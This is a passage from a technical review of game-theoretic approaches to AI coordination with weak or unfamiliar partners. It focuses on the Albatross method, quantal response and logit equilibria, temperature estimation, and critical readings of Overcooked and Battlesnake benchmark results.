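The smooth best response can also be derived as the best policy for a player who values both utility and randomness. Such a player maximizes

Σ_a π(a) u(a) + H(π)/τ, where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

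H is the entropy of the policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each action's probability to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives ln π(a) = τ u(a) + constant, which is the logit rule. The formula in the main text of Mahlau and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign from the entropy and, as written, would reward predictability. The proof in the appendix uses the correct sign, so the slip doesn't affect the method.

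Since τ multiplies utility, doubling every payoff in a game has the same effect as doubling τ, so τ is not a measure of a person's intelligence that carries over from one task to another. Goeree and colleagues likewise see no reason in advance to expect a value fitted to one experiment to predict another with different subjects and payments. This supports estimating τ afresh with each partner, as Albatross does.

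The logit rule describes one player's choice, given what the others do. But the others also choose noisily, and each player's noise changes what is good for everyone else. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) accounts for this by defining a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player responds noisily to the actual, noisy behaviour of the others. A logit equilibrium is one that uses the logit rule. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. They also fitted the model to data from several experiments by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter value that makes the observed choices most probable. Albatross also uses maximum likelihood, but during a game instead of after an experiment.

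The kitchen game shows how the loop works. Let p be the probability that the partner serves and q the probability that the agent relies on it. For the agent, relying is better than working alone by p − 0.6. For the partner, serving matters only when the agent relies on it, so serving is better than idling by exactly q. In a logit equilibrium both conditions hold at once:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(p − 0.6))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−τq))

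At p = 0.6 the agent is indifferent, so q = 0.5, and the partner's odds of serving are exp(τ/2). Those odds have to equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The turning point is therefore τ = 2 ln 1.5, about 0.81. Other values need a numerical solution:

| τ of both players | Partner serves | Agent relies | Best response to this partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Alone |
| 0.5 | 56% | 50% | Alone |
| 0.81 | 60% | 50% | Either |
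| 1 | 62% | 51% | Rely |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | Rely |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | Rely |

The partner improves faster than the agent because, until the partner becomes reliable, the agent does about equally well whether or not it relies on the partner. Once the partner is reliable, the agent relies on it more, which gives the partner more reason to serve.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more. Goeree and colleagues applied the logit equilibrium, with the same precision of 0.4, to two games that Cooper and colleagues had run in the laboratory. In a prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory predicts no cooperation, people cooperated 20–25% of the time, close to the logit prediction. In the other game, each player did best by choosing differently from the other, but both wanted the same role. In the Nash equilibrium that treats the players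 alike, each gives way 25% of the time. The logit equilibrium predicts about 40%, and people gave way 37% of the time.

Critics have objected that quantal response can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if the errors attached to different actions may follow different distributions or depend on one another. The logit version allows neither, so it can't explain, for example, people who choose the worse of two options more than half the time.

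### What the partner expects of the agent

In a logit equilibrium every player has the same τ, but an agent trained to help a weak partner should play as well as it can. Game theorists already had a model of one strong and one weak player. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the strong player commits to the policy that gives it the highest payoff, given that the weak player will observe that policy and respond by the logit rule. The classic application is security agencies' patrols, which an attacker can watch before acting.

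Mahlau and colleagues reject this model for strangers because it requires the weak player to know the strong player's policy. The weak player hasn't seen that policy in a first encounter, and it would be odd to assume that a player who can't work out its own best move can work out someone else's. They instead model a weak partner as playing its part in a logit equilibrium, as if everyone in the game shared its temperature τ. The agent plays a smooth best response to that, with a high response temperature τ_R. They call the combination a smooth best response logit equilibrium. Several weak partners can each have a different τ.

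In the kitchen game, the difference matters when the partner has τ = 0.6. If this partner knew that the agent would always rely on it, serving would be worth 1 more than idling, and it would serve 65% of the time. The Stackelberg agent therefore relies on it, expecting to earn 0.65. It would rely on any partner with τ above ln 1.5 (about 0.41), which is half the earlier turning point. But a partner with τ = 0.6 who has never met the agent, and expects it to be as erratic as itself, serves only 57% of the time, so relying on that partner earns 0.57. Under the new concept, the agent works alone and earns 0.6.

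The new concept is also easier to compute. Once the logit equilibrium of a small game is known, the agent's response can be found by applying the logit rule once. The Stackelberg version requires searching over all the policies the agent could commit to. Milec and colleagues give an example in which the payoff has three separate peaks even though the strong player has only two actions and the weak one has four. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard in multi-step games with hidden information, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

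The result is an equilibrium only in a loose sense, because the partner responds as if the agent were as weak as itself, when the agent is actually much stronger. It is closer to a hierarchy of reasoning in which the agent thinks one step further than its partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that training against a frozen opponent always produces a level-1 policy in this hierarchy, one step above whatever the opponent does.

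There is also some tension in the reason for rejecting the Stackelberg model. Milec and colleagues note that a weak player who doesn't know the strong player's policy in advance can learn it by playing or observing. Albatross needs episodes long enough for the agent to learn about its partner, yet it assumes that the partner learns nothing about the agent meanwhile. That assumption is reasonable for the first few seconds in a kitchen, but less so after several minutes.

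### How Albatross learns its responses

Calculating the new equilibrium exactly would mean working through the entire tree of possible games again for every new estimate of τ. Albatross instead approximates it with neural networks, using a modified version of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play. AlphaZero searches ahead from the current position to find a better move than its network would choose alone, then trains the network to reproduce that choice.

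AlphaZero's usual search concentrates on promising lines of play. This is much less useful in simultaneous games, where whether a line is promising depends on what the other players do at the same moment. Albatross instead searches every combination of actions to a fixed depth.

Training has two stages. The first produces a proxy model, which imitates players of every skill level:

1. At the start of each training game, the program draws a temperature τ, up to a maximum of 10, and gives it to the network along with the state of the game.
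2. At each step, the program expands the tree of joint actions to the fixed depth, and the network estimates the value of every position at the bottom.
3. Positions that share a parent differ only in the players' last actions, so their values form a small payoff table like the one for the kitchen game. A solver finds the logit equilibrium of that table at temperature τ.
4. The expected payoff in that equilibrium becomes the value of the parent, and the process repeats until it reaches the current position.
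5. The network learns to predict the equilibrium policy and value at that position directly.

The solver starts with every player choosing at random, then repeatedly moves each player's policy towards a smooth best response to the others. In the kitchen game at τ = 5, the agent relies on its partner only 38% of the time in the first full response, because a random partner isn't worth relying on. The partner already serves 92% of the time. In the second response, the agent relies on its partner 83% of the time, and after several more the policies settle at the values in the table above. In some games this process would cycle, so the solver takes smaller and smaller steps.

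Using a separate logit response at each decision is also an older idea, from *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), which extended the 1995 theory to games with many steps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that, for a single player, the multi-step logit equilibrium is the soft Bellman equation, the basis of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives an entropy bonus. The proxy model is in effect a multi-player version of such an agent, with an adjustable bonus.

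In the second stage, the proxy model stops learning and a response model trains against it. The program draws a temperature for every player except the agent. The search works as before, except that the proxy model supplies the partners' action probabilities and the agent's policy is a smooth best response to them. The partners' moves in the training games also come from the proxy model, so the agent practises in situations that weak partners create and that ordinary self-play would rarely reach.

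An infinite τ_R would give an exact best response. Mahlau and colleagues chose a finite value because a network's estimates always contain small errors, which can make an exact best response jump between two actions of almost equal value. They demonstrated the problem in Battlesnake, a game in which snakes try to outlive each other on a grid. In one position with two equally good moves, the computed Nash equilibrium swung between them as training continued, while the logit equilibrium hardly changed. In an Overcooked layout, training with the smooth response also gave slightly higher and more consistent scores.

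The trained response model behaves in ways that correspond directly to Rely and Alone. In the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, one cook has a shorter path to the serving point and the other a shorter path to the onions. When a soup is ready and Albatross's estimate of its partner is high, it leaves the delivery to the partner and fetches an onion for the next soup. When the estimate is low, it fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself.

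### Estimating the temperature during play

To use the response model with a stranger, Albatross needs a value for τ. For each observed step k, let a_k be the action the partner took and u_k(a) the utility of each action it could have taken. By the logit rule, the logarithm of the probability of everything the partner has done so far is

l(τ) = Σ_k [ τ u_k(a_k) − ln Σ_a exp(τ u_k(a)) ]

The estimate is the τ that maximizes this sum. The sum's slope at a given τ is the utility of the action the partner chose minus the average utility that a player with temperature τ would have obtained, added up over all steps. If the partner has done better than such a player, the estimate should be higher than that τ, and if it has done worse, lower.

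The maximum is easy to find because l is concave, which means that its slope never increases as τ rises, so there are no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. It is concave because raising τ raises the hypothetical player's average utility at a rate equal to the variance of the utilities under its policy, and a variance can't be negative. Standard optimization software can solve problems of this form, as Reverdy and Leonard (2015) explain in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*. Albatross uses a simpler method. It checks the slope at the middle of the allowed range, keeps the upper half if the slope is positive and the lower half if not, and repeats.

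The variance also determines how much can be learned about a partner's skill from each observation. A partner's choice is informative when a mistake would make the outcome much worse, but almost nothing can be learned from it when all the options are about equally good.

The utilities depend on what the partner expects the agent to do. The natural standard is optimal play, but a game with several equilibria has no single optimal policy for the agent, so Albatross uses the proxy model at its highest temperature as the reference. In the kitchen game, take the equilibrium at τ = 5. The agent relies 87.4% of the time, so serving is worth 0.874 more than idling. If the partner serves in seven of ten rounds, the best estimate is the τ at which it would serve 70% of the time:

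exp(0.874 τ) = 7/3, so τ ≈ 0.97

This is above the turning point of 0.81, so the agent's best response is to rely on the partner, but only by a small margin. At τ = 0.97, the proxy model predicts that the partner will serve 62% of the time, and an agent using a smooth best response with a temperature of 10 would choose Rely only 55% of the time.

The prediction of 62% is lower than the observed 70% because the two steps make different assumptions about what the partner expects. The estimate assumes the partner is responding to an agent that relies on it 87% of the time, while the proxy model at τ = 0.97 assumes the agent does so about half the time. The agent therefore wrongly works alone when the partner serves between 60% and 67% of the time. This mistake reduces the agent's payoff by at most 0.07 per round, but watching the partner for longer would not correct it because it comes from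 the method itself.

Chance is a bigger problem with so few observations. A partner who really serves 70% of the time has a 65% chance of serving at least seven times in ten rounds. In the other 35% of cases, the estimate falls below the turning point and the agent works alone.

No τ of zero or above can describe the careless partner from the earlier example, who serves 30% of the time, because even a random partner serves half the time. The best-fitting value is −0.97. If the allowed range starts at zero, the agent treats this partner as random and works alone. This is the right decision despite the wrong prediction, because the agent only needs to predict accurately enough to pick the right response.

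Overcooked gives the agent more evidence about its partner, which chooses among six actions at every step. When Albatross played with a human proxy, its estimate settled after 10 to 30 of the 400 steps. Mahlau and colleagues describe it as converging to the true temperature, but a program that copies people has no true temperature, only one that fits it best. They ran a stricter test with the proxy model as partner, since its temperature is known. With strong partners, Albatross earned less when it had to estimate the temperature than when it received the true value, by an amount that depended on the layout. They also deliberately gave Albatross fixed, wrong temperatures for the human proxy. Small errors had little effect, but seriously overestimating the partner lowered the reward a lot. The exception was Forced Coordination, where higher values worked better because the agent had learned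 little from training with nearly random partners.

### A population generated by theory

Mahlau and colleagues present their method as an alternative to training with an ensemble of diverse agents, but Albatross trains against simulated partners too. The proxy model is a population with a member for every value of τ. If ρ_τ is the member with temperature τ, the response model maximizes the average of

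J(π(· | τ), ρ_τ)

over the temperatures drawn in training. This is the objective of population training, except that the agent's policy also depends on τ.

An agent that knows τ can learn a separate response for each value, so the mix of values in training affects only how accurately it learns each response. Mahlau and colleagues could therefore draw temperatures near the two ends of the range more often, because neural networks tend to be least accurate there. On a small Battlesnake board where they could calculate the exact equilibrium, this reduced the error over most of the range.

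The half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play make whatever mistakes they haven't yet learned to avoid, including serious ones. The proxy model makes minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely. If the third premise is true of people, the proxy model's mistakes should be more realistic to practise with. But a population of self-play agents can contain several conventions, while the proxy model learns only one equilibrium for each temperature.

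Researchers can also use theory to design training partners, so that the agent doesn't have to estimate anything about its partner during play. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built 45 partners from findings about human physiology. Each has its own reaction delays, a pause after every action, and a threshold below which it doesn't notice changes in speed or tilt. The task is to land a spacecraft, with the partner controlling the side thrusters and the agent the main engine. The agent remembers the game so far but has no explicit model of its partner. In preliminary tests, agents trained with these partners matched the strongest rival methods in cross-play. The researchers had planned a study with people but had not yet run it. These partners are imperfect for a different reason from Albatross's,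 because a slow partner can make a serious mistake simply by reacting too late, and a single temperature describes that badly.

The game-theoretic approach can estimate more than skill. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of robots that carry an object together when one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't move past a certain angle. A helper robot watches the faulty robot work with another partner, then takes over as its partner on a new task with obstacles. Like McKelvey and Palfrey, Ye and colleagues model both robots as responding noisily to each other. The helper calculates how probable both robots' observed actions would be under each possible fault, allowing for uncertainty about their temperatures.

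The equilibrium model makes the healthy robot's behaviour informative, because it compensates for its partner's fault. In simulations with two fixed robot arms, using both robots' actions instead of only the faulty one's roughly halved the error in identifying the fault. After eight demonstrations, these were the success rates on the new tasks:

| Setting | Possible faults | Helper ignores the fault | Helper infers the fault | Helper knows the fault |
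|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 2,665 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| Two fixed robot arms | 172 | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Two mobile robot arms | 475 | 26% | 63% | 70% |

These results show how much a few observations can reveal when the model of the partner is right. They don't test whether the model is right, because Ye and colleagues used the same behavioural model to generate the demonstrations and to interpret them. Albatross's tests with its own proxy model have the same limitation, but its tests with partners that copy people do not.

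### What the method requires

Mahlau and colleagues say that the episode has to be long enough to estimate τ, which is one of three practical limits they state. Estimating τ took up to 30 steps in their experiments. A game of Tron, the simplest version of Battlesnake they used, lasts at most 24 steps, and they doubt that the method would work in anything shorter. They suggest starting from a prior estimate, perhaps based on the partner's position on an online leaderboard. In the kitchen game, such a prior would prevent many of the errors that come from judging a partner on ten rounds.

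The number of agents has to be small, because the search considers every combination of their actions. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 combinations per step, and four cooks would have 1,296. Over three steps, two cooks have 46,656 combinations and four would have more than two billion. Mahlau and colleagues searched three steps ahead in two-player Battlesnake but only one step ahead in Overcooked, where the method depends mostly on the network's value estimates.

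The third requirement is a simulator that the search can use to predict the result of each combination of actions. This rules out Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, because it doesn't allow planning. Mahlau and colleagues suggest that Albatross could learn its own model of the game, as AlphaZero's successor MuZero does. Population training doesn't need such a simulator, because an agent can learn by trial and reward in any game it can play repeatedly.

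## What the Overcooked comparisons show

Mahlau and colleagues base their claim about cooperation mainly on one experiment. They trained Albatross from five random seeds in each of the five original Overcooked layouts, then paired it with a human proxy. The comparison agents came from self-play, a group trained together, Fictitious Co-Play, Trajectory Diversity, Maximum Entropy training and PECAN. Albatross scored highest in four layouts, and on average it beat PECAN, the previous best method, by 37.6%. The exception was Forced Coordination, where an agent can't make up for a weak partner by doing more itself.

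Albatross's behaviour fits the theory behind it. Mahlau and colleagues measured the mutual information between its policy and the proxy model's, or how much one cook's action reveals about the other's. This was close to zero with a random partner and rose with the partner's temperature, so Albatross coordinates with capable partners and works largely alone with weak ones.

PECAN also has a partner model, which sorts partners by skill into three learned categories. The 37.6% therefore reflects the difference between those categories and a continuous estimate based on game theory, along with the systems' other differences. It does not measure the effect of having a partner model compared with having none.

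### Partners with fixed habits

Mahlau and colleagues also paired Albatross with six scripted partners that Yu and colleagues had written to test Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Each script repeats one habit, or alternates between two, whatever the reward. These are the average scores:

| Layout | Partner's habit | Best of three other population methods | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Albatross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
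| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in the pot | 334.8 | 376.8 | 342.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in the pot and delivers soup | 298.5 | 300.1 | 309.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 124.0 | 121.2 | 143.9 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes on counters | 107.3 | 115.4 | 117.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 | 119.6 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 | 78.9 |

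Albatross leads in five rows, but only its leads with the two partners who leave onions on counters clearly exceed the variation between training runs. Those leads are 20 and 12 points per game, and one soup is worth 20. Still, Albatross had trained only with partners who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and these scripted partners violate that assumption completely, so matching a method designed for partners with odd habits is a good result.

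Hidden-Utility Self-Play clearly outperforms Albatross with the partner who only loads the pot. This may be because a single temperature poorly describes a partner who does one job reliably and never does the other. But incomplete training could also explain the gap. Mahlau and colleagues report that Albatross's training had not fully converged in Asymmetric Advantages, where it fell short even with a near-optimal partner whose temperature it knew.

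The scores for the four population methods exactly match those in Yu and colleagues' paper, including the standard deviations. Mahlau and colleagues evidently copied them and ran only Albatross, using their own version of the game. Yu and colleagues' table has four more rows, from two kitchens with tomatoes, for which Albatross has no scores. In one of those rows, the partner only puts tomatoes in the pot, which would have been the hardest test for an agent that judges its partners only by skill.

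### What else could explain the gain

Albatross learns by searching over joint actions in a simulator, while PECAN learns by trial and reward. The search stops when training ends, so Albatross doesn't plan ahead during the test games, but it may simply have been trained better. The two systems also use different neural networks. Albatross trained for 48 hours on two graphics cards, and Mahlau and colleagues don't report matching this amount of computation to that of any other method in Overcooked.

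Differences in training can matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented the older population methods, they used pools of 36 partners, 100 million training steps and large batches of games. They then tested the agents with the same human proxies as earlier studies. These are the scores for Maximum Entropy training, averaged over the two starting positions:

| Layout | Best score published earlier, by any method | Maximum Entropy training, reimplemented | Gain |
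|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 113 | 248 | 119% |
| Coordination Ring | 100 | 163 | 63% |
| Counter Circuit | 55 | 110 | 99% |

In all three layouts, reimplementing an existing method brought a larger gain than the 37.6% gap between Albatross and PECAN. Some of that gain may come from differences between versions of the game. Mahlau and colleagues warn that the versions vary greatly in difficulty and that it is hard to tell which one a study used, so they adopted PECAN's rules. But they don't say whether they retrained the population agents for their main comparison or took the scores from earlier papers. *PECAN* took the scores for four of the five methods it was compared with from the paper that introduced Maximum Entropy training.

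An ablation, which removes one part of a system and tests what is left, could show how much the partner model contributes. Mahlau and colleagues report only one ablation in Overcooked, which changes how sharply Albatross responds to its partner but keeps the partner model. PECAN was tested without its partner model. Without the encoder that classifies partners, the agent scored 14.4 points lower on average, and without the blended training partners it scored 18.1 points lower. Either change brought it down to about the level of Maximum Entropy training or below. In PECAN, identifying the partner and training with more varied partners were about equally important, and neither helped much alone. This is better evidence for partner modelling than the 37.6%, although PECAN's partner model uses learned categories, not game theory.

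The human proxy is a further problem. In the recordings of human play, 58% of all actions are "do nothing". Mahlau and colleagues suggest this is probably because the game ran too fast for people to react. A program that copies these recordings mostly stands still, so Carroll and colleagues, who made the recordings, forced any cook stuck in one place for more than three steps to take a random action. PECAN and Mahlau and colleagues also removed waiting from the proxy's options. The "human" in these tests therefore never chooses to wait and sometimes moves at random. That may suit an agent that expects random mistakes, though PECAN was tested with the same kind of proxy.

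Yu and colleagues also found that the proxies' paths through the kitchen cover only a small part of the range of paths real players take. Tests with proxies can therefore miss differences that matter to a human partner. Mahlau and colleagues did not test Albatross with people, whereas the PECAN study recruited 15 players.

### A fairer test in Battlesnake

Mahlau and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in Battlesnake between Albatross and a version of AlphaZero that uses the same kind of search but assumes that everyone plays well. Both had the same hardware and total training time, so each of Albatross's two stages got half of that time. Both systems played against search programs, which play better the more moves they are allowed to examine.

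Albatross did better than AlphaZero throughout. Its advantage was usually largest against weak opponents and nearly vanished against strong ones, who make few mistakes to exploit. In the two-player game with randomly placed food, however, the advantage was largest against opponents of medium strength, who made poor moves that AlphaZero did not predict but still played well enough to win some games.

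In one cooperative experiment, four snakes on a larger board all tried to keep the group alive for as long as possible. Albatross did slightly better than AlphaZero with weak partners and no better with strong ones. The board fills up quickly, so scores had little room to differ, but this is the paper's only cooperative test that holds the search and the training budget fixed. The result suggests that expecting partners to make mistakes is better than expecting none. It doesn't test Mahlau and colleagues' claim about population training, because AlphaZero was trained by self-play and no population-trained agent took part.

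### Unfamiliar situations as a rival explanation

Gessler and colleagues object to the benchmark. Agents might do worse in cross-play than in self-play because some training runs went badly, because their conventions clash, or because, like Bob in the button game, they have never practised in the situations a new partner creates. Gessler and colleagues suspected that this lack of practice also explained much of the gap in Overcooked. They had noticed that when a human player left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

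To test this, they trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and another ten by a method they call state augmentation:

1. All ten agents play with one another, and the program saves every tenth state of these games.
2. Each agent then trains with copies of itself as usual, except that every game starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The program repeats both steps ten times, with the same total amount of training as in ordinary self-play.

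The agents therefore practise in situations that unfamiliar partners create, but they never train with those partners. If incompatible conventions were the main problem, this should help little. These were the results:

| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary | Cross-play, augmented | Gap, ordinary | Gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
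| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and no pair of augmented agents failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mostly from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

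The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where state augmentation removed 87% of the gap. It removed 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The 40% figure understates the improvement, because the augmented agents also got better at playing with themselves, which widens the gap. Some of them scored about 300 points in self-play, compared with 200 to 220 for ordinary agents. Incompatible conventions may explain part of the remaining gap, but so may pairing fast agents with slower ones.

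The conclusion is slightly less secure because all ten agents draw their starting states from the same collection, so their training runs are not fully independent. These common starting states could lead the agents to similar habits, which separate developers' agents would not share. Gessler and colleagues tested the augmented agents only with one another, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to other partners.

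### Whether this explains Albatross's results

Albatross also practises in many unfamiliar situations, because its training partners range from random to nearly optimal and the random ones leave onions and dishes where a competent player would not. This practice might help it cooperate better with a human proxy even if its estimate of the temperature added nothing. The half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play provide the same kind of practice.

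The best evidence against this explanation is the experiment in which Mahlau and colleagues gave Albatross fixed, wrong temperatures. The network and its training were the same in every case, yet its score fell sharply when the given temperature was far too high. PECAN did very poorly in a similar test, when its researchers identified the human proxy to it as a copy of itself. Both agents therefore use the information they are given about their partner. But an agent trained to rely on such information will do worse when it is false, and might have done well without any. Mahlau and colleagues didn't test this by training a second agent with Albatross's partners, search and budget but without the temperature.

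A related difficulty is that the human proxy is the only sort of partner in the test. In most layouts, Albatross did best with a fixed temperature close to its own estimate for the proxy, so a well-chosen constant might do about as well as an estimate made during play. Estimating the temperature is most useful when skill varies widely from one partner to the next, and a test of that ability should mix partners of different skill.

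Two results suggest that identifying the partner helps an agent beyond making it familiar with more situations. In PECAN's ablation, the agent did worse without the encoder, even though it still trained with varied partners. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* infers what its partner intends and then picks a policy from a set. In Overcooked, it did better than a single best response, whether or not the agents could see the whole kitchen.

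Gessler and colleagues' objection is also limited because they paired competent agents trained by the same method, whereas Albatross is meant for partners who may be incompetent. With such partners, the right action can depend on who the partner is, even in a familiar situation. The one-round kitchen game, for example, has no unfamiliar states, but an agent still earns more if it can tell steady partners from careless ones.

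The same is true of Asymmetric Advantages. Competent agents have no cross-play gap there, so the layout tests nothing by Gessler and colleagues' measure. But *PECAN* reports its largest gain with a human proxy on this layout, 26.8% over the best earlier method, and it is also where Albatross chooses between delivering a soup and leaving it to its partner. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ad hoc teamwork is harder because partners vary more in skill and strategy, and that the original Overcooked was a challenging test of it.

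So the original layouts can still show whether an agent copes with weak partners, but they show much less about conventions. All of Albatross's cooperative results in Overcooked come from these layouts.

### Kitchens that require adaptation

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with many situations would not be enough. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction, and starting positions are random. Only one cook can see which of several possible recipes is wanted. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook that ignores its partner and alternates between two recipes scores zero on average.

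The three kinds of new layout each have a simple and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, but takes a penalty for doing so. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor this feedback, so the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the informed cook uses.

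Gessler and colleagues trained agents by four methods, with ten seeds each. The Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with checkpoints from eight self-play agents. These are the average cross-play scores:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
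| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Paired with copies of themselves, the self-play agents scored between 145 and 194. They had developed their own signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, which unfamiliar partners misread. With those partners, most averages in the first four layouts were near zero or negative, so the agents did little better than they would have by ignoring each other, and often worse.

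Population training had the best cross-play score in all four of those layouts, but that score never exceeded about two soups per game. Its agents also scored badly, between 22 and 95, when paired with copies of themselves, which suggests that they had not learned the task well. Gessler and colleagues think that a larger population might help. Scores varied widely from pair to pair, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

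State augmentation made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook layout. There, the partner's cooking shows the recipe without any private code, so a cook that has seen enough kitchens can infer it. In the Test-Time Protocol layouts, the cooks have to agree on a code while they play, and none of the four methods trains an agent to do that.

Gessler and colleagues did not test Albatross or any other agent that explicitly estimates a property of its partner. The published version of Albatross could not have been tested, because it requires every player to see the full state. The results show that training with a modest population of partners is not enough in these kitchens, but they don't show that a game-theoretic model would do better.

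### Later comparisons

No other team appears to have published a comparison that includes Albatross, so its 37.6% still comes only from its developers' own experiment. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training and three newer methods, using the original five layouts with ten seeds, human proxies and real people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) also tests its agents with people. One of its baselines, PACE, rewards the agent for identifying its partner, so comparisons of this kind now include partner modelling, but in a learned form and without game theory.

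Unequal training is also a problem in Kang and colleagues' study. The researchers followed each method's official implementation, so most agents trained for 30 million steps, but one trained for 100 million and another for 3 billion. They also tuned their own method separately for each game.

Their other test game shows that success in Overcooked may be a poor predictor of success in games with more conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid with four goals, and each must reach a different one. The agents can see everything, but there are 24 ways to divide the goals. When playing with copies of themselves, agents trained by each method scored between 942 and 990. In cross-play, Fictitious Co-Play fell to 236 and Maximum Entropy training to 128.

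Kang and colleagues' method scored 957 in cross-play. It trains the agent with partners that are penalized for entering certain states, which pushes them towards different goals. The agent also learns to predict its partners' actions, an idea taken from an earlier system called E3T. But E3T scored only 131 in cross-play, so prediction alone can't explain the result. In this game, the choice of training partners seems to explain most of the difference.

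## Whether game theory can tell which convention a partner follows

In the game with four goals, a rational team avoids the 232 combinations in which two or more agents pick the same goal, but rationality gives it no reason to prefer any one of the 24 that work. This is the same equilibrium selection problem as in the two-plan game. A partner model whose only parameter is how rational the partner is therefore has no basis for predicting which of the 24 the partner will follow. Game theorists have long looked for a rule that picks one equilibrium in every game. Harsanyi and Selten published a general one in 1988, but Treutlein and colleagues note that computing it for large games is infeasible. The rule would also help only if the stranger followed it too.

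### How a rational partner can look random

Suppose that in the two-plan game Albatross has learned plan A, and that it meets a partner who always plays B. The partner's choice makes sense if it expects B in return. But Albatross scores each of the partner's actions by how well it fits Albatross's own convention, so A counts as worth 1 and B as worth 0. Under the logit rule, a partner with temperature τ then plays B with probability 1/(1 + e^τ), and the log-likelihood after K observations is

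l(τ) = −K ln(1 + e^τ)

This falls as τ rises, so if the range of temperatures starts at 0, the best estimate is 0. The partner has made the same choice every time, yet the estimate describes a player who chooses at random. More observations strengthen the support for this mistaken estimate. After ten rounds, the record is almost 500 times as likely under random play as under a temperature of 1.

The mistake also lowers the agent's reward. At τ = 0 the proxy model predicts each plan half the time, so both plans look equally good and the agent has no reason to switch to B. It earns about 0.5 per round throughout the game. An agent that copied its partner's last move would earn 1 in every round after the first.

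A negative temperature would correctly predict B here, but only because there are two plans. With ten equally good plans, it could at best rule out the agent's own plan and spread the prediction over the other nine.

Mahlau and colleagues say that they implicitly solve the selection problem by using the equilibrium the proxy model happened to learn as the reference. This determines which equilibrium the agent uses, but a stranger may use a different one.

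The reference is also partly arbitrary, because it can depend on where the solver starts. Mahlau and colleagues studied an example similar to the two-plan game, but with a penalty for not matching. They found a single logit equilibrium at τ = 0 and τ = 1 and several at τ = 10, where their solver reached different equilibria from different starting points. In the two-plan game itself, tossing a coin is the only logit equilibrium up to τ = 2. Above that, there is also one equilibrium that favours A and one that favours B. A solver that started from an exact coin toss would stay there, because both plans do equally well against a coin toss. In practice, small errors in the network's value estimates would presumably tip it towards one plan or the other.

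Even a partial clash of conventions distorts the estimate. Suppose eight of every ten decisions have one right answer, the other two are matters of convention, and each apparent mistake lowers the payoff by 1. A partner who gets all eight right but follows the other convention in the remaining two has an estimated temperature of ln 4, or about 1.4. The agent then expects a mistake one time in five in every decision. It underestimates the partner's reliability in the first eight and still can't predict what the partner will do in the other two.

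The problem is the missing reference for plan B, not the logit rule. If the agent also had that reference, the log-likelihood under it would be −K ln(1 + e^−τ), which rises with τ. Five observations would then be about 32 times as likely from a skilled B player as from a random one. So a temperature model can identify a convention quickly, provided that its designers have included that convention.

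### Focal points

Game theorists also have ways to choose a convention without a list. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed choosing a focal point, an option that stands out and that each person can expect the other to notice. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, even though meeting there is no better than meeting anywhere else.

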